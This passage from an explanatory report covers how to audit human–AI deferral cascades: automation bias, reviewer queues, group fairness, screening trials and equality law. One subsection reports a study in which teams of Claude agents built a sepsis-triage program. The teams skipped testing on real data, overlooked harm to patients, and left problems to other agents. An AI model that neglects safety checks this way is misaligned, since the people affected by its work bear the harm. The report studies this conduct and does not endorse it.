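- **Earlier characteristics.** Applicants just above and just below should be similar in age, type of claim and anything else that was settled before the deferral.
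- **False thresholds.** The same calculation at 0.88, where the decider doesn't change, should normally find no gap.

Even when these checks succeed, the result applies only to cases near the threshold. In the office, an auditor who had only this result might conclude that deferral does harm, although it averts 1,300 errors overall. The method also needs many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 8% and 12%, the auditor would need about 880 expert-checked applications on each side of the threshold, and more in practice because of the line fitting. If the office has used two thresholds at different times, the auditor may, with further assumptions, be able to estimate the effect for scores between them.

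Both methods also assume that deferring one case doesn't change the result of another. In a real office it often does, because reviewers share a queue and the cases they have already seen can influence how they judge the next one.

### Results on stored data

Palomba and colleagues tried both methods with seven deferral systems on one artificial and four real data sets. On tweets that might contain hate speech, the best system's effect per deferred case was about 2 points when it deferred every case and 30 points when it deferred only the tenth it ranked most suitable. There were also clear gains on chest X-rays and images of everyday objects.

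Photographs of galaxies were the exception. Deferral reduced accuracy at coverage levels below 70%, because the model was better at the task than the people. At 80% and 90% coverage, overall accuracy rose, but the effect of 7 to 10 points per deferred case was not statistically significant after correction for the many tests. Overall accuracy alone would therefore have overstated the evidence that deferral helped.

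Regression discontinuity worked well on the artificial data. At 20% coverage, people were 36 points less accurate than the model at the threshold, and at 60% they were 49 points more accurate. The difference was indistinguishable from zero between 40% and 50% coverage, where the whole system was most accurate. This is what theory predicts, since at the best threshold it should make no difference whether the model or a person decides the next case. On the real data, most estimates were too imprecise to be useful.

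The human answers in the real data were stored annotations, often picked at random from those of several annotators. None of the annotators worked through a queue or saw a model's draft, so the experiments test the statistics but not the conditions in which reviewers work.

### A randomised test in breast screening

Random assignment avoids the need for continuity, and the Swedish MASAI trial used it to test routing by an AI score. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to AI-supported screening. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

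In the AI group, software scored each examination and gave the radiologists decision support. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations went to a single reader. That averages about 1.1 readings per examination instead of two, which fits the 44% fall in workload that the trial measured.

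Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. The higher rate doesn't show that the single readings were safe, because a cancer that the only reader missed would not appear in the count. The latest results therefore include interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (about 82 women) and 1.76 in the standard group (about 93).

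The ratio between the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, and the interval's upper limit was below that, so the AI-supported version passed. The trial did not show that AI support reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity (the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears) was 98.5% in both groups.

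This is strong evidence that a score can direct human attention safely, but radiologists still read every mammogram, so coverage was zero. The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from that of decision support, because the AI group had both. Routing alone might have led to more missed cancers, with the support more than making up for them. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, adds that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

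Other trials don't settle the matter because they tested different arrangements. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI with a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists and a Korean study in which AI supported radiologists who read alone. The review advises against using the pooled figure.

The benefits office could run a small version of such a trial. For three months, it could randomly assign applications with large-model scores between 0.80 and 0.90 to the model or a reviewer, except where the law requires a human decision. Nobody yet knows which of the two decides these applications better, so neither group of applicants would be at an obvious disadvantage.

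### Testing the reviewers

The case-by-case comparison shows 950 applications that both the model and the reviewers got wrong, but it doesn't show why the reviewers got them wrong. They may have found the same applications difficult, or they may have followed the draft when they could have found the right answer themselves.

Hiding the draft can separate these explanations. The auditor picks half of the deferred applications at random and removes the model's answer from the reviewers' screen. Suppose the error rates come out like this:

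| | Draft right | Draft wrong | All deferred applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer sees the draft** | 3.3% | 38% | 12% |
| **Reviewer decides blind** | 8% | 22% | 11.5% |

The drafts prevent many errors when they are right and cause many when they are wrong, so the totals are almost the same with and without them. An auditor who looked only at the last column could miss both effects. Of the 950 shared errors, about 550 would have happened without the drafts, and automation bias accounts for the other 400.

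The office might keep most of the benefit by showing the draft only after the reviewer has recorded a first decision. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this order reduced over-reliance. Explanations from the model are a less dependable remedy. They helped when checking the model's answer was easier than doing the task alone, but in other experiments they made people rely on the model more.

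**Seeded cases** are files with known answers that the auditor slips into the queue. They could be old applications with the names changed, for which several experts have agreed on the right decision. Some need wrong drafts and others right ones, because otherwise reviewers could pass by rejecting every draft. The files must look ordinary, and their outcomes must not reach a real applicant. If the auditor adds two files with wrong drafts and two with right ones to the usual 40 a day, reviewers will see 100 of each in ten weeks. If they followed 38 of the 100 wrong drafts, the true rate at which they follow wrong drafts would probably be between 29% and 48%.

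**Override rates** are easy to collect, but they don't show whether reviewers improve decisions. The office's reviewers change 18% of the drafts, and 86% of their changes are right (1,550 out of 1,800). A reviewer who changed 18% at random would have the same override rate but would be right only a quarter of the time. The rate does matter for the legal question of whether a human really took part. It also varies a great deal between settings. In *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, laboratory participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in 7% of cases, while several field studies report that officials frequently override recommendations.

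**Time per case** is most useful as a comparison. A reviewer who checks the drafts should usually spend longer on a seeded file whose draft contradicts the documents than on a file whose draft matches them. If both typically take four minutes, the reviewer may not be opening the documents.

The auditor should repeat these tests after reviewers have worked with the system for some time. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes experiments in which systems that gave direct answers led participants to rely on them more over time. When the answers later became wrong, participants were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Reviewers' ability to work without the system may also decline. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before their clinics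 introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so changes in patients or season could explain part of the fall.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments on automation bias give very different rates, partly because they use different denominators. The highest rates come from studies that count only the cases where the advice was wrong. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

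Sánchez cautions that no system in clinical use is wrong as often as the experiment's 12 times in 40 (30%). This objection is weaker for a cascade, because the deferred cases are the ones that are difficult for the model, and the office's drafts are wrong on 25% of them.

Rates look much lower when they are calculated over every case. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. They corrected a wrong judgement 29 times, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

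*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports an even lower rate. Pathologists lost accuracy after seeing the model's answer in 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6%, and only 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. But the model was wrong only 120 times, so those 12 amount to a tenth of its errors. Overall, assistance improved the pathologists' accuracy considerably. The benefit would be smaller in a cascade, because a cascade normally sends people the cases where the model is weakest.

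People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the United States Military Academy with the general public. One group switched from their own first answer to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases and the other in 3.9%, but both groups more often dismissed correct advice. An auditor who tests only for automation bias could therefore push reviewers towards the opposite mistake.

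A missing alert can mislead a reviewer as much as a wrong one. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI failed to flag a cancer, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. The benefits office should therefore plant some test files whose drafts omit a problem, such as an undeclared second income, as well as some whose drafts misstate one.

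Training and warnings may not be enough. Sánchez also describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received deliberate errors in three of six case descriptions still reasoned less accurately than those who received none. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped a little or not at all. Effort also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected the AI's mistakes less often when a correction took extra work. If the office's software accepts a draft with one click but requires a written reason for changing it, that design encourages agreement.

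### Queues

Reviewers who decide well can still produce handover failures if they decide too late. If raising the small model's threshold sends the office's reviewers 3,000 extra files a year, about 52 files arrive each working day. The reviewers can handle only 40, so the backlog grows by 12 a day. After three months, roughly 750 files are waiting, which is nearly four weeks' work.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best deferral rule when experts have limited time. The system should defer a case if

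$$c_e(1-h) > M_t(b)$$

where h is the chance that the model is right, c_e is the cost of a wrong answer, and M_t(b) is the cost of adding one more case to a queue of length b at time t. That last cost includes the expert's work and the extra waiting, whether the new case waits or delays others. No fixed threshold is therefore best on both quiet and busy days.

A test on 50,000 medical examination questions compared a system that accounted for the queue of cases waiting for experts with one that ignored it. The two did about equally well when experts finished each case before the next arrived. When the experts were slower, the system that ignored the queue did much worse.

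Their model assumes that the experts are always right. In the office, reviewers sometimes make mistakes, which reduces the benefit of waiting for a review. Suppose the large model has a 20% chance of being wrong about an application and a reviewer has a 12% chance. Deferral then lowers the risk of error by eight percentage points. If the office judges that each working day of delay harms an applicant 1% as much as a wrong decision, an eight-day wait, which corresponds to a queue of 320 files, cancels the benefit.

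An auditor can use the case records to compare reviewers' error rates and time per file on days with short and long queues. If errors rise with the backlog, the 13-point benefit measured over the whole year doesn't apply to the busiest weeks, and it wouldn't predict the effect of a new threshold that makes every week busy.

### When the deferred cases are too similar

Both the number of cases and their mix can affect reviewers. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) began by testing which cases three common deferral methods pass on. In a set of chest X-rays, only 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred about a tenth of all X-rays, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those showing a collapsed lung. In a set of tweets, making one category rare in training raised its share of the deferred cases from about half to about 90%. Models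 tend to be less certain about kinds of cases that were rare in training, so reviewers receive many of them.

The researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, and the other two saw 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. All the images came from the same two pools, so the smooth galaxies were no harder in one group than in another. The group that saw mostly smooth galaxies classified 62% of them correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group and 79% in the group that saw few. The same pattern appeared for non-smooth galaxies. Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the other two, because people did worse on the kind they saw most.

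This is the opposite of what research on airport security would suggest, since screeners tend to miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times. In the uneven groups, participants who switched to a different answer were more likely to be wrong if they had just given a long run of identical answers. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis. The participants were also paid volunteers who had no particular expertise and received no feedback, so professional reviewers might behave differently.

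The benefits office has reason to check because its large model proposes a grant in four out of five deferred applications. If the software presents files in random order, previous decisions should not affect the next one. An auditor can test whether refusals become more common after ten grants in a row. If they do, the office could tell reviewers what mix to expect, a remedy that Pesenti and colleagues suggest but did not test.

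### Handovers between AI agents

In many cascades, the next decider is another model, and more cascades now use teams of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that such teams can check less carefully than a single agent.

In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same Claude model from Anthropic.

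The teams' programs usually caught fewer sepsis cases. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 with two versions of Claude Opus, but only 1 and 5 with two less capable models. In a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points. How a model performs alone, or in a team on another task, is therefore a poor guide to how a team will behave.

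To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it when they did. Agents kept to their own part of the job, which in humans is called diffusion of responsibility. These behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. On the news task, they accounted for the gap consistently in only one model, so the explanation is less certain there.

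The most reliable way to close the gap was to combine a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and had permission to change any part of it. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, and neither did a group chat.

These teams all used Claude models, and they were building software rather than passing cases along a cascade. But each stage of a cascade can similarly leave a problem for another to handle. The small and large models may both accept the form reader's income figure, and the reviewer may see only the draft. An auditor can test for this by introducing an error at the start, such as a weekly income in the box for monthly income, and recording which stage, if any, detects it.

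## Testing fairness across groups

The invented office gets 3.6% of its decisions wrong, but that average doesn't show who is affected. Suppose its applicants fall into two groups, A with 80,000 people a year and B with 20,000. The groups could differ by sex, age, ethnicity, disability or first language. A cascade can treat them differently because its models are less accurate for one group, or because its deferral rule sends more of one group into the slower human queue. An auditor has to test for both, since narrowing one difference can widen the other.

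### Five measures for each group

The auditor needs each group's coverage, selective accuracy, reviewer accuracy, whole-system error and waiting time. In this example, an automatic decision takes one day and a review takes fifteen.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Automatic decisions | 74,000 | 16,000 |
| Coverage | 92.5% | 80% |
| Wrong automatic decisions | 1,480 | 920 |
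| Selective accuracy | 98% | 94.25% |
| Reviewed applications | 6,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong decisions by reviewers | 720 | 480 |
| Reviewer accuracy | 88% | 88% |
| Whole-system error | 2.75% | 7% |
| Average wait | 2.05 days | 3.8 days |

If c is a group's coverage, s its selective accuracy and r its reviewer accuracy, then

$$\text{error} = c(1-s) + (1-c)(1-r), \qquad \text{wait} = c \cdot 1 + (1-c) \cdot 15$$

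Reviewers are equally accurate for both groups, yet B's error rate is two and a half times A's. Even if automatic decisions were as accurate for B as for A, B's error rate would fall only to 4%, still above A's 2.75%, because more of B's applications go to reviewers, who get the hard files and err more often.

The office could instead loosen the thresholds for B until its coverage reached 92.5%. Both groups would then wait an average of 2.05 days, but the models would decide 2,500 more of B's applications. If the models got 15% of those wrong, compared with the reviewers' error rate of 12%, B's overall error rate would rise to about 7.4%. Equal error rates would not guarantee equal waits. At its present coverage, B could reach an error rate of 2.75% only if the models made at most 70 errors in its 16,000 automatic decisions, and its applicants would still wait 3.8 days on average.

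The totals also don't show the direction of the errors. If most of A's errors are overpayments and most of B's are refusals of people who qualify, B is worse off even at the same error rate. The auditor should therefore measure separately the share of qualifying people who are refused and the share of non-qualifying people who are approved. Equalised odds, a common fairness standard, requires both rates to be the same in every group.

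Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, point out that a fair model and a fair human can form an unfair system. Suppose that, in both groups, automatic decisions were wrong 3% of the time and reviewers 12% of the time. With the coverage in the table, A's error rate would be 3.7% and B's 4.8%. An auditor who tested the models and the reviewers separately would find no disparity in either.

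Their remedy is to choose the model and the deferral rule together, subject to a limit on unfairness, the number of reviews, or both. They prove that finding the best fixed rule can be computationally intractable even when the only limit is on reviews, so they let the rule decide at random whether to defer some cases. A benefits office might struggle to explain to applicants why they were sent to a reviewer at random.

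### Getting the figures

The office's logs contain coverage and waiting times for everyone. The other three measures require correct answers, and the source of those answers can bias the comparison. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines decisions whose correctness becomes known only for the people accepted, as when a lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Groups that look equally qualified among those accepted may differ in the whole population. The benefits office would have a similar problem if it knew the correct answers only for reviewed files. It would find a 12% error rate in both groups and might report no disparity.

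A random audit sample avoids this, but a simple one contains too few people from the smaller group. Of 1,500 automatic decisions picked at random, only about 267 would come from group B. The estimated gap between the groups' automatic error rates (3.75 percentage points) would then have a margin of error of about ±2.9 points. Sampling 750 decisions from each group reduces the margin to about ±1.9 points for the same amount of expert time, but the office has to weight the two groups by their real sizes when it calculates an overall error rate. If the groups differ by ethnicity or health, the data protection conditions described earlier apply.

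Group B may contain a small group that fares much worse. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing deferral methods because developers usually check them only for broad groups, even though deferral by confidence has a disparate impact on small subgroups. Its method uses evidence from the broader groups that contain a small subgroup, and defers only where the data rule out every consistent prediction. An auditor can partly make up for small samples by pooling several years of them, provided the system hasn't changed much.

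*Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risk of relying on a single measure. Its system predicts whether a pupil will answer the next mathematics question correctly and passes the 20% most uncertain predictions to a teacher. Mitton and colleagues call the deferrals fair because the deferral rate was between 16% and 23% in each quarter of pupils ranked by ability. The weakest quarter had the lowest rate, so the system isn't simply handing weak pupils to teachers. But this doesn't show that the remaining predictions are equally accurate for weak and strong pupils, and the low rate could mean that the model is overconfident about the weak ones.

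Low coverage for a group can also be deliberate. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions could use uncertainty as an excuse to defer people they would rather not serve. An auditor who suspects this should compare the models' accuracy for each group just below the threshold. If the models would have been right on 97% of B's deferred applications there but only 85% of A's, B's scores are too low relative to A's, whether or not anyone lowered them on purpose.

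### When a higher threshold widens the gap

If an office finds too many errors in group B, raising its thresholds for everyone can make things worse for B. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), using five data sets in which models are known to rely on a misleading cue. They divided each data set into groups by correct answer and cue, then tracked accuracy in the lowest-accuracy group as the threshold rose and coverage fell.

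| Data set | Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy of the worst group as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land behind the bird | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung on X-rays | Chest tube or other device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
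| MultiNLI | How one sentence relates to another | Negation words | Rose more slowly than in other groups |

Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. In CelebA, the worst group was blond men, who made up 1,387 of 162,770 training photographs. Most blond people in the data are women, so a model can learn to use gender as a shortcut and confidently label a blond man's hair "not blond". In MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

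Doctors commonly treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so the X-ray model learned to associate tubes with fluid and did worst on patients who had fluid but no device. Some of these patients may be undiagnosed and untreated, and a confidence threshold would not catch the model's confident mistakes about them.

To explain the results, Jones and colleagues give each answer a margin M. This equals the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong, on a scale where zero means that the model is guessing. A threshold t removes the answers with margins between −t and t, which leaves

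$$\text{selective accuracy}(t) = \frac{P(M \ge t)}{P(M \ge t) + P(M \le -t)}$$

In the worst groups, an unusually large share of the wrong answers were confident, so raising the threshold did not defer them. For a broad class of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, raising the threshold increases accuracy if the model gets at least half of the group's cases right without deferral, and reduces it otherwise. In CelebA's worst group, accuracy without deferral was below half. This rule doesn't explain the mixed results on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where the worst groups started above half but had lopsided distributions with a long tail of confident errors.

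A lopsided distribution could cause the same trouble in the benefits office, even though its models are right about most of B's applications. Suppose the office raises both thresholds, which sends another 2,000 of A's applications and 1,000 of B's to reviewers. The models had been wrong on 300 of A's extra applications but only 40 of B's, because most of their errors about B are high-confidence. Selective accuracy rises from 97.3% to 97.6% overall but drops from 94.25% to 94.1% for B. If reviewers still err 12% of the time, B's whole-system error rises from 7% to 7.4% and its average wait from 3.8 to 4.5 days, while A's error rate falls slightly.

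### Comparing the rule with an even-handed one

A higher threshold may help every group but help some much more than others. Jones and colleagues measure this with a group-agnostic reference, an imaginary rule that lets through the same total numbers of right and wrong answers as the real one but picks them without regard to group. On the worst groups, the real rules did substantially worse than this reference. A second way of scoring confidence gave similar results.

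The office can make the same comparison because its large model drafts an answer to every application it defers. Of the 2,500 wrong drafts from the earlier example, suppose 1,700 concern A and 800 concern B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong machine answers before deferral | 3,180 | 1,720 |
| Wrong answers that the rule defers | 1,700 (53%) | 800 (47%) |
| Error rate of automatic decisions | 2.0% | 5.75% |
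| The same under the even-handed rule | 2.2% | 4.8% |

The even-handed rule would leave a gap of 2.6 percentage points between the groups' automatic decisions, compared with the actual 3.75. So most of the gap comes from the models, but the deferral rule widens it. Reviewers also prevent fewer errors per deferred application in B, a net 320 among 4,000 (8 per 100), compared with 980 among 6,000 (about 16 per 100) in A. They are equally accurate for both groups, but a smaller share of the drafts they receive from B are wrong.

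The reference is useful for an audit but can't replace the rule, because applying it requires already knowing which answers were wrong. It is also hard to match. Jones and colleagues prove that a model can do at least as well as the reference at every threshold only if the worst group has more near-guesses than the others, at least in proportion to its higher error rate. Without deferral, the office's models would be wrong on 4.0% of A's applications and 8.6% of B's. To meet this condition, a single model with those error rates would have to be close to guessing at least 2.2 times as often for B as for A. Equal coverage and equal accuracy therefore conflict when a model serves one group worse, because protecting that group from errors means deferring it more often.

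The best remedy is a model that is about equally accurate for all groups before any deferral. Jones and colleagues trained such models with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss over everyone. With these models, higher thresholds consistently improved the worst group's accuracy, at about the same rate as the reference, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs group labels during training, which many organisations don't have.

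These experiments show that the problem can be severe, but not how common it is, because the data sets were chosen for their misleading cues. They also tested only the model's own decisions, and did not include human reviewers or measure the harm from waiting.

Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) try to address group fairness and human review together in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*. They train a separate model for each group and another program that assigns each image to one of these models or to a combination of models and a clinician. Training requires group labels, but the finished system can be used without knowing a patient's group. They also measure fairness at every level of coverage, which avoids approving a system at one threshold when it would fail at another. Across four sets of medical images, their system scored 1.1 to 3.6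 points higher than an earlier fair-deferral method on a 100-point measure that combines accuracy with equality between groups. However, the clinicians were simulated and made mistakes at random, whereas real clinicians may make mistakes on the same images as the models.

### When deferral makes a cascade fairer

Madras and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion. They trained systems to defer to a human, using one data set on whether US defendants reoffend and another on patients' health. The training penalized unequal error rates between groups in the final decisions, whether the model or the human made them. A second program simulated the human and received some information that the model lacked.

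They tried three kinds of simulated reviewer:

- **Accurate but indifferent to fairness.** Learned deferral gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than a rule with a fixed penalty for each deferral. Most of the benefit came from the model making the system fairer.
- **Strongly biased.** The system deferred the two groups at different rates to counteract the reviewer's bias, and adjusted how much it deferred overall.
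- **Unreliable for one subgroup.** The researchers reversed about 30% of the reviewer's decisions on younger defendants in one data set and on men in the other. The system learned to defer these people less often. The most accurate systems also had the highest accuracy for the worst-served of four subgroups, even without the fairness penalty.

The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different systems. Jones and colleagues studied models trained for average accuracy, with a threshold added afterwards that took no account of groups or of who received the deferred cases. Madras and colleagues gave their system the reviewer's answer to every training case and each person's group. The benefits office has the kind of system that Jones and colleagues studied, so it should expect the same problems unless its own figures show otherwise.

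Getting into the second position would be expensive because the office would need reviewers' decisions and correct answers for thousands of applications, including many that reviewers don't normally see. The data would also have to be recent, because a new team might make different mistakes. The errors of a simulated reviewer that follow a stable pattern are easier to learn than those of a team with changing staff and a growing queue. A fairness penalty also protects only the groups specified in it.

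### The applicant's English

A deferral rule can treat groups differently without any information about group membership. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (Koul, 2026) tested whether the wording of a text affects which model receives it. The test concerned routing, but a cascade that uses text length as a sign of difficulty could have the same problem.

Koul took 37,704 sentences by people learning English and paired each with a corrected version. A router assigned each version to one of three models by length, sending longer ones to stronger models. The learner's version went to a weaker model than the corrected one in 1,272 pairs and to a stronger model in 474. In the other 95% of pairs, both versions went to the same model. Learners often leave out articles and prepositions, which shortens their sentences and can send them to a weaker model.

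The effect depends on the measure of difficulty. With a standard readability formula, 1,147 learner texts went to a weaker model and 2,194 to a stronger one. Errors and missing punctuation made these texts look more complex. An auditor therefore has to test the measure that the system uses.

Koul separately tested whether the weaker models gave worse answers, using 279 factual questions, each in standard English and in rule-generated African American and Indian English versions. The length-based router again sent both kinds of variant to weaker models more often than to stronger ones, but this caused no significant loss of accuracy. Accuracy on the African American English questions was 43.0% with the models the router chose and 42.3% with those it would have chosen for the standard versions. For Indian English, the figures were 34.1% and 34.8%. Each difference is about two questions, and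 they go in opposite directions. The questions were short and similar in length, so the result may not hold for long application forms.

The models themselves caused a larger difference. The strongest one, a version of Anthropic's Claude, answered 60.2% of the standard English questions correctly, 52.3% of the African American English ones and 48.4% of the Indian English ones. The smallest model did badly on all three, with no significant difference between them. The paper's abstract says that every model was significantly worse on non-standard English, but the results don't support this for the smallest model, or for the middle one on African American English. Moving a question to a stronger model improved accuracy for every group but helped speakers of standard English most, so equal routing would not have given the groups equally accurate answers.

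The benefits office can run a similar test on its own applications. It could take 500 forms with free-text answers, have someone rewrite them in standard English without changing the facts, and put both versions through the cascade. If rewriting changes the route or the decision far more often in one direction than the other, the office has found a disparity without knowing who wrote the original forms.

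### Can a neutral threshold be unlawful?

In the invented office, group B's applicants are 2.7 times as likely as group A's to go to a reviewer, although the thresholds are the same for everyone. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a neutral uncertainty threshold like this can amount to unlawful discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010.

They think it is unlikely to be direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Uncertainty depends on many things, including missing data and conflicting information, so it is not a close enough stand-in for any of these characteristics. Indirect discrimination is more plausible. It occurs when a rule that applies to everyone puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot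 justify it. The argument has three steps:

1. The threshold is a "provision, criterion or practice", the Act's term for the kind of rule it covers.
2. The rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage if the model is more often uncertain about its members. They go to manual review more often, wait longer and depend more on the judgement of whichever official gets the file. The case is stronger if the uncertainty comes from poor calibration that the organisation could have corrected.
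3. The organisation must then show that the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reducing errors. It has to show that sending uncertain cases to people really does reduce errors, and that no less discriminatory alternative would do.

The second step is open to dispute in a cascade. Data protection law treats human review as a safeguard, and the office's reviewers make fewer mistakes on group B's deferred applications than the large model would. A court would have to weigh that benefit against the fifteen-day wait. The evidence for the third step is stronger, because the office can show that deferral prevents a net 320 errors a year in group B. The office would still have to explain why it had not recalibrated the scores or shortened the queue. If reviews took five days instead of fifteen, the gap between the groups' average waits would fall from 1.75 days to half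 a day, with no change to the thresholds.

Sargeant and colleagues also mention separate thresholds for each group as a possible alternative, but these carry their own legal risk. A threshold that depends on an applicant's race treats people differently because of race, and UK law generally allows no justification for direct discrimination. Improving the model's calibration for the badly served group is safer, provided the model doesn't use group membership when it decides.

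The same Act also requires public bodies to consider how their work affects equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to investigate whether their facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The finding did not require proof that the software was biased. Sargeant and colleagues conclude that a public body should ask the supplier about calibration within each group before buying a system, and keep checking afterwards. A UK benefits office could therefore break the law by never producing the table of five measures, even if the table would have shown no difference between groups.

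### Warnings or withheld predictions

*Unequal Uncertainty* compares two ways of presenting an uncertain case to a human. The software can withhold the model's prediction, so the person decides unaided, or show it with a warning. Sargeant and colleagues consider warnings easier to defend in law. Withholding creates two classes of applicant, those whose official sees a prediction and those whose official doesn't, while a warning keeps the process the same for everyone. Withholding also discards information that may be useful even when the model is unsure.

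This advantage is smaller in a cascade. In their hypothetical loan and sentencing cases, a person makes every decision. In the benefits office, the models decide 90,000 applications alone, so applicants are already split into two classes whatever the reviewers see. A warning would change what a reviewer sees after a deferral, but it wouldn't shorten the wait or change who waits.

Sargeant and colleagues also doubt that warnings improve decisions. A reviewer may ignore the warning and accept a wrong prediction. They worry most about cases where the model correctly predicts, but with low confidence, that someone is a good risk, and the reviewer takes the warning as a reason to refuse. If this happens more often to a protected group, the warning harms the people it was supposed to protect. Warnings that appear too often also lose their effect. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court required five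 written warnings with reports from COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Sargeant and colleagues think these are unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because judges have limited means of evaluating the program and tend to stay close to a score once they have seen it.

One experiment suggests that withholding an AI system's prediction can give better results. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs deferred by an AI system contained an animal. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when told only that the system had deferred. The reported averages imply that they were right about 59% of the time when they also saw the system's prediction, which is similar to seeing a prediction with a warning. The researchers chose photographs so that the system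 was wrong on half of them, which makes its predictions less useful than usual, and they doubt that the result applies to other tasks.

Withholding has costs too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, who might need treatment for up to three conditions. The figures below cover the conditions for which the AI's prediction was nearly always wrong:

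| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld, with a notice | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the prediction brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still missed more of the needed ones. They may have taken the notice to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues found little of this effect among clinicians who had used AI tools before, but that comparison was exploratory. In a benefits office, a reviewer could similarly overlook an allowance because the software had left that part of the draft blank. If the models are more often uncertain about group B, its applicants would lose more allowances this way,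 even with reviewers who treated every file alike.

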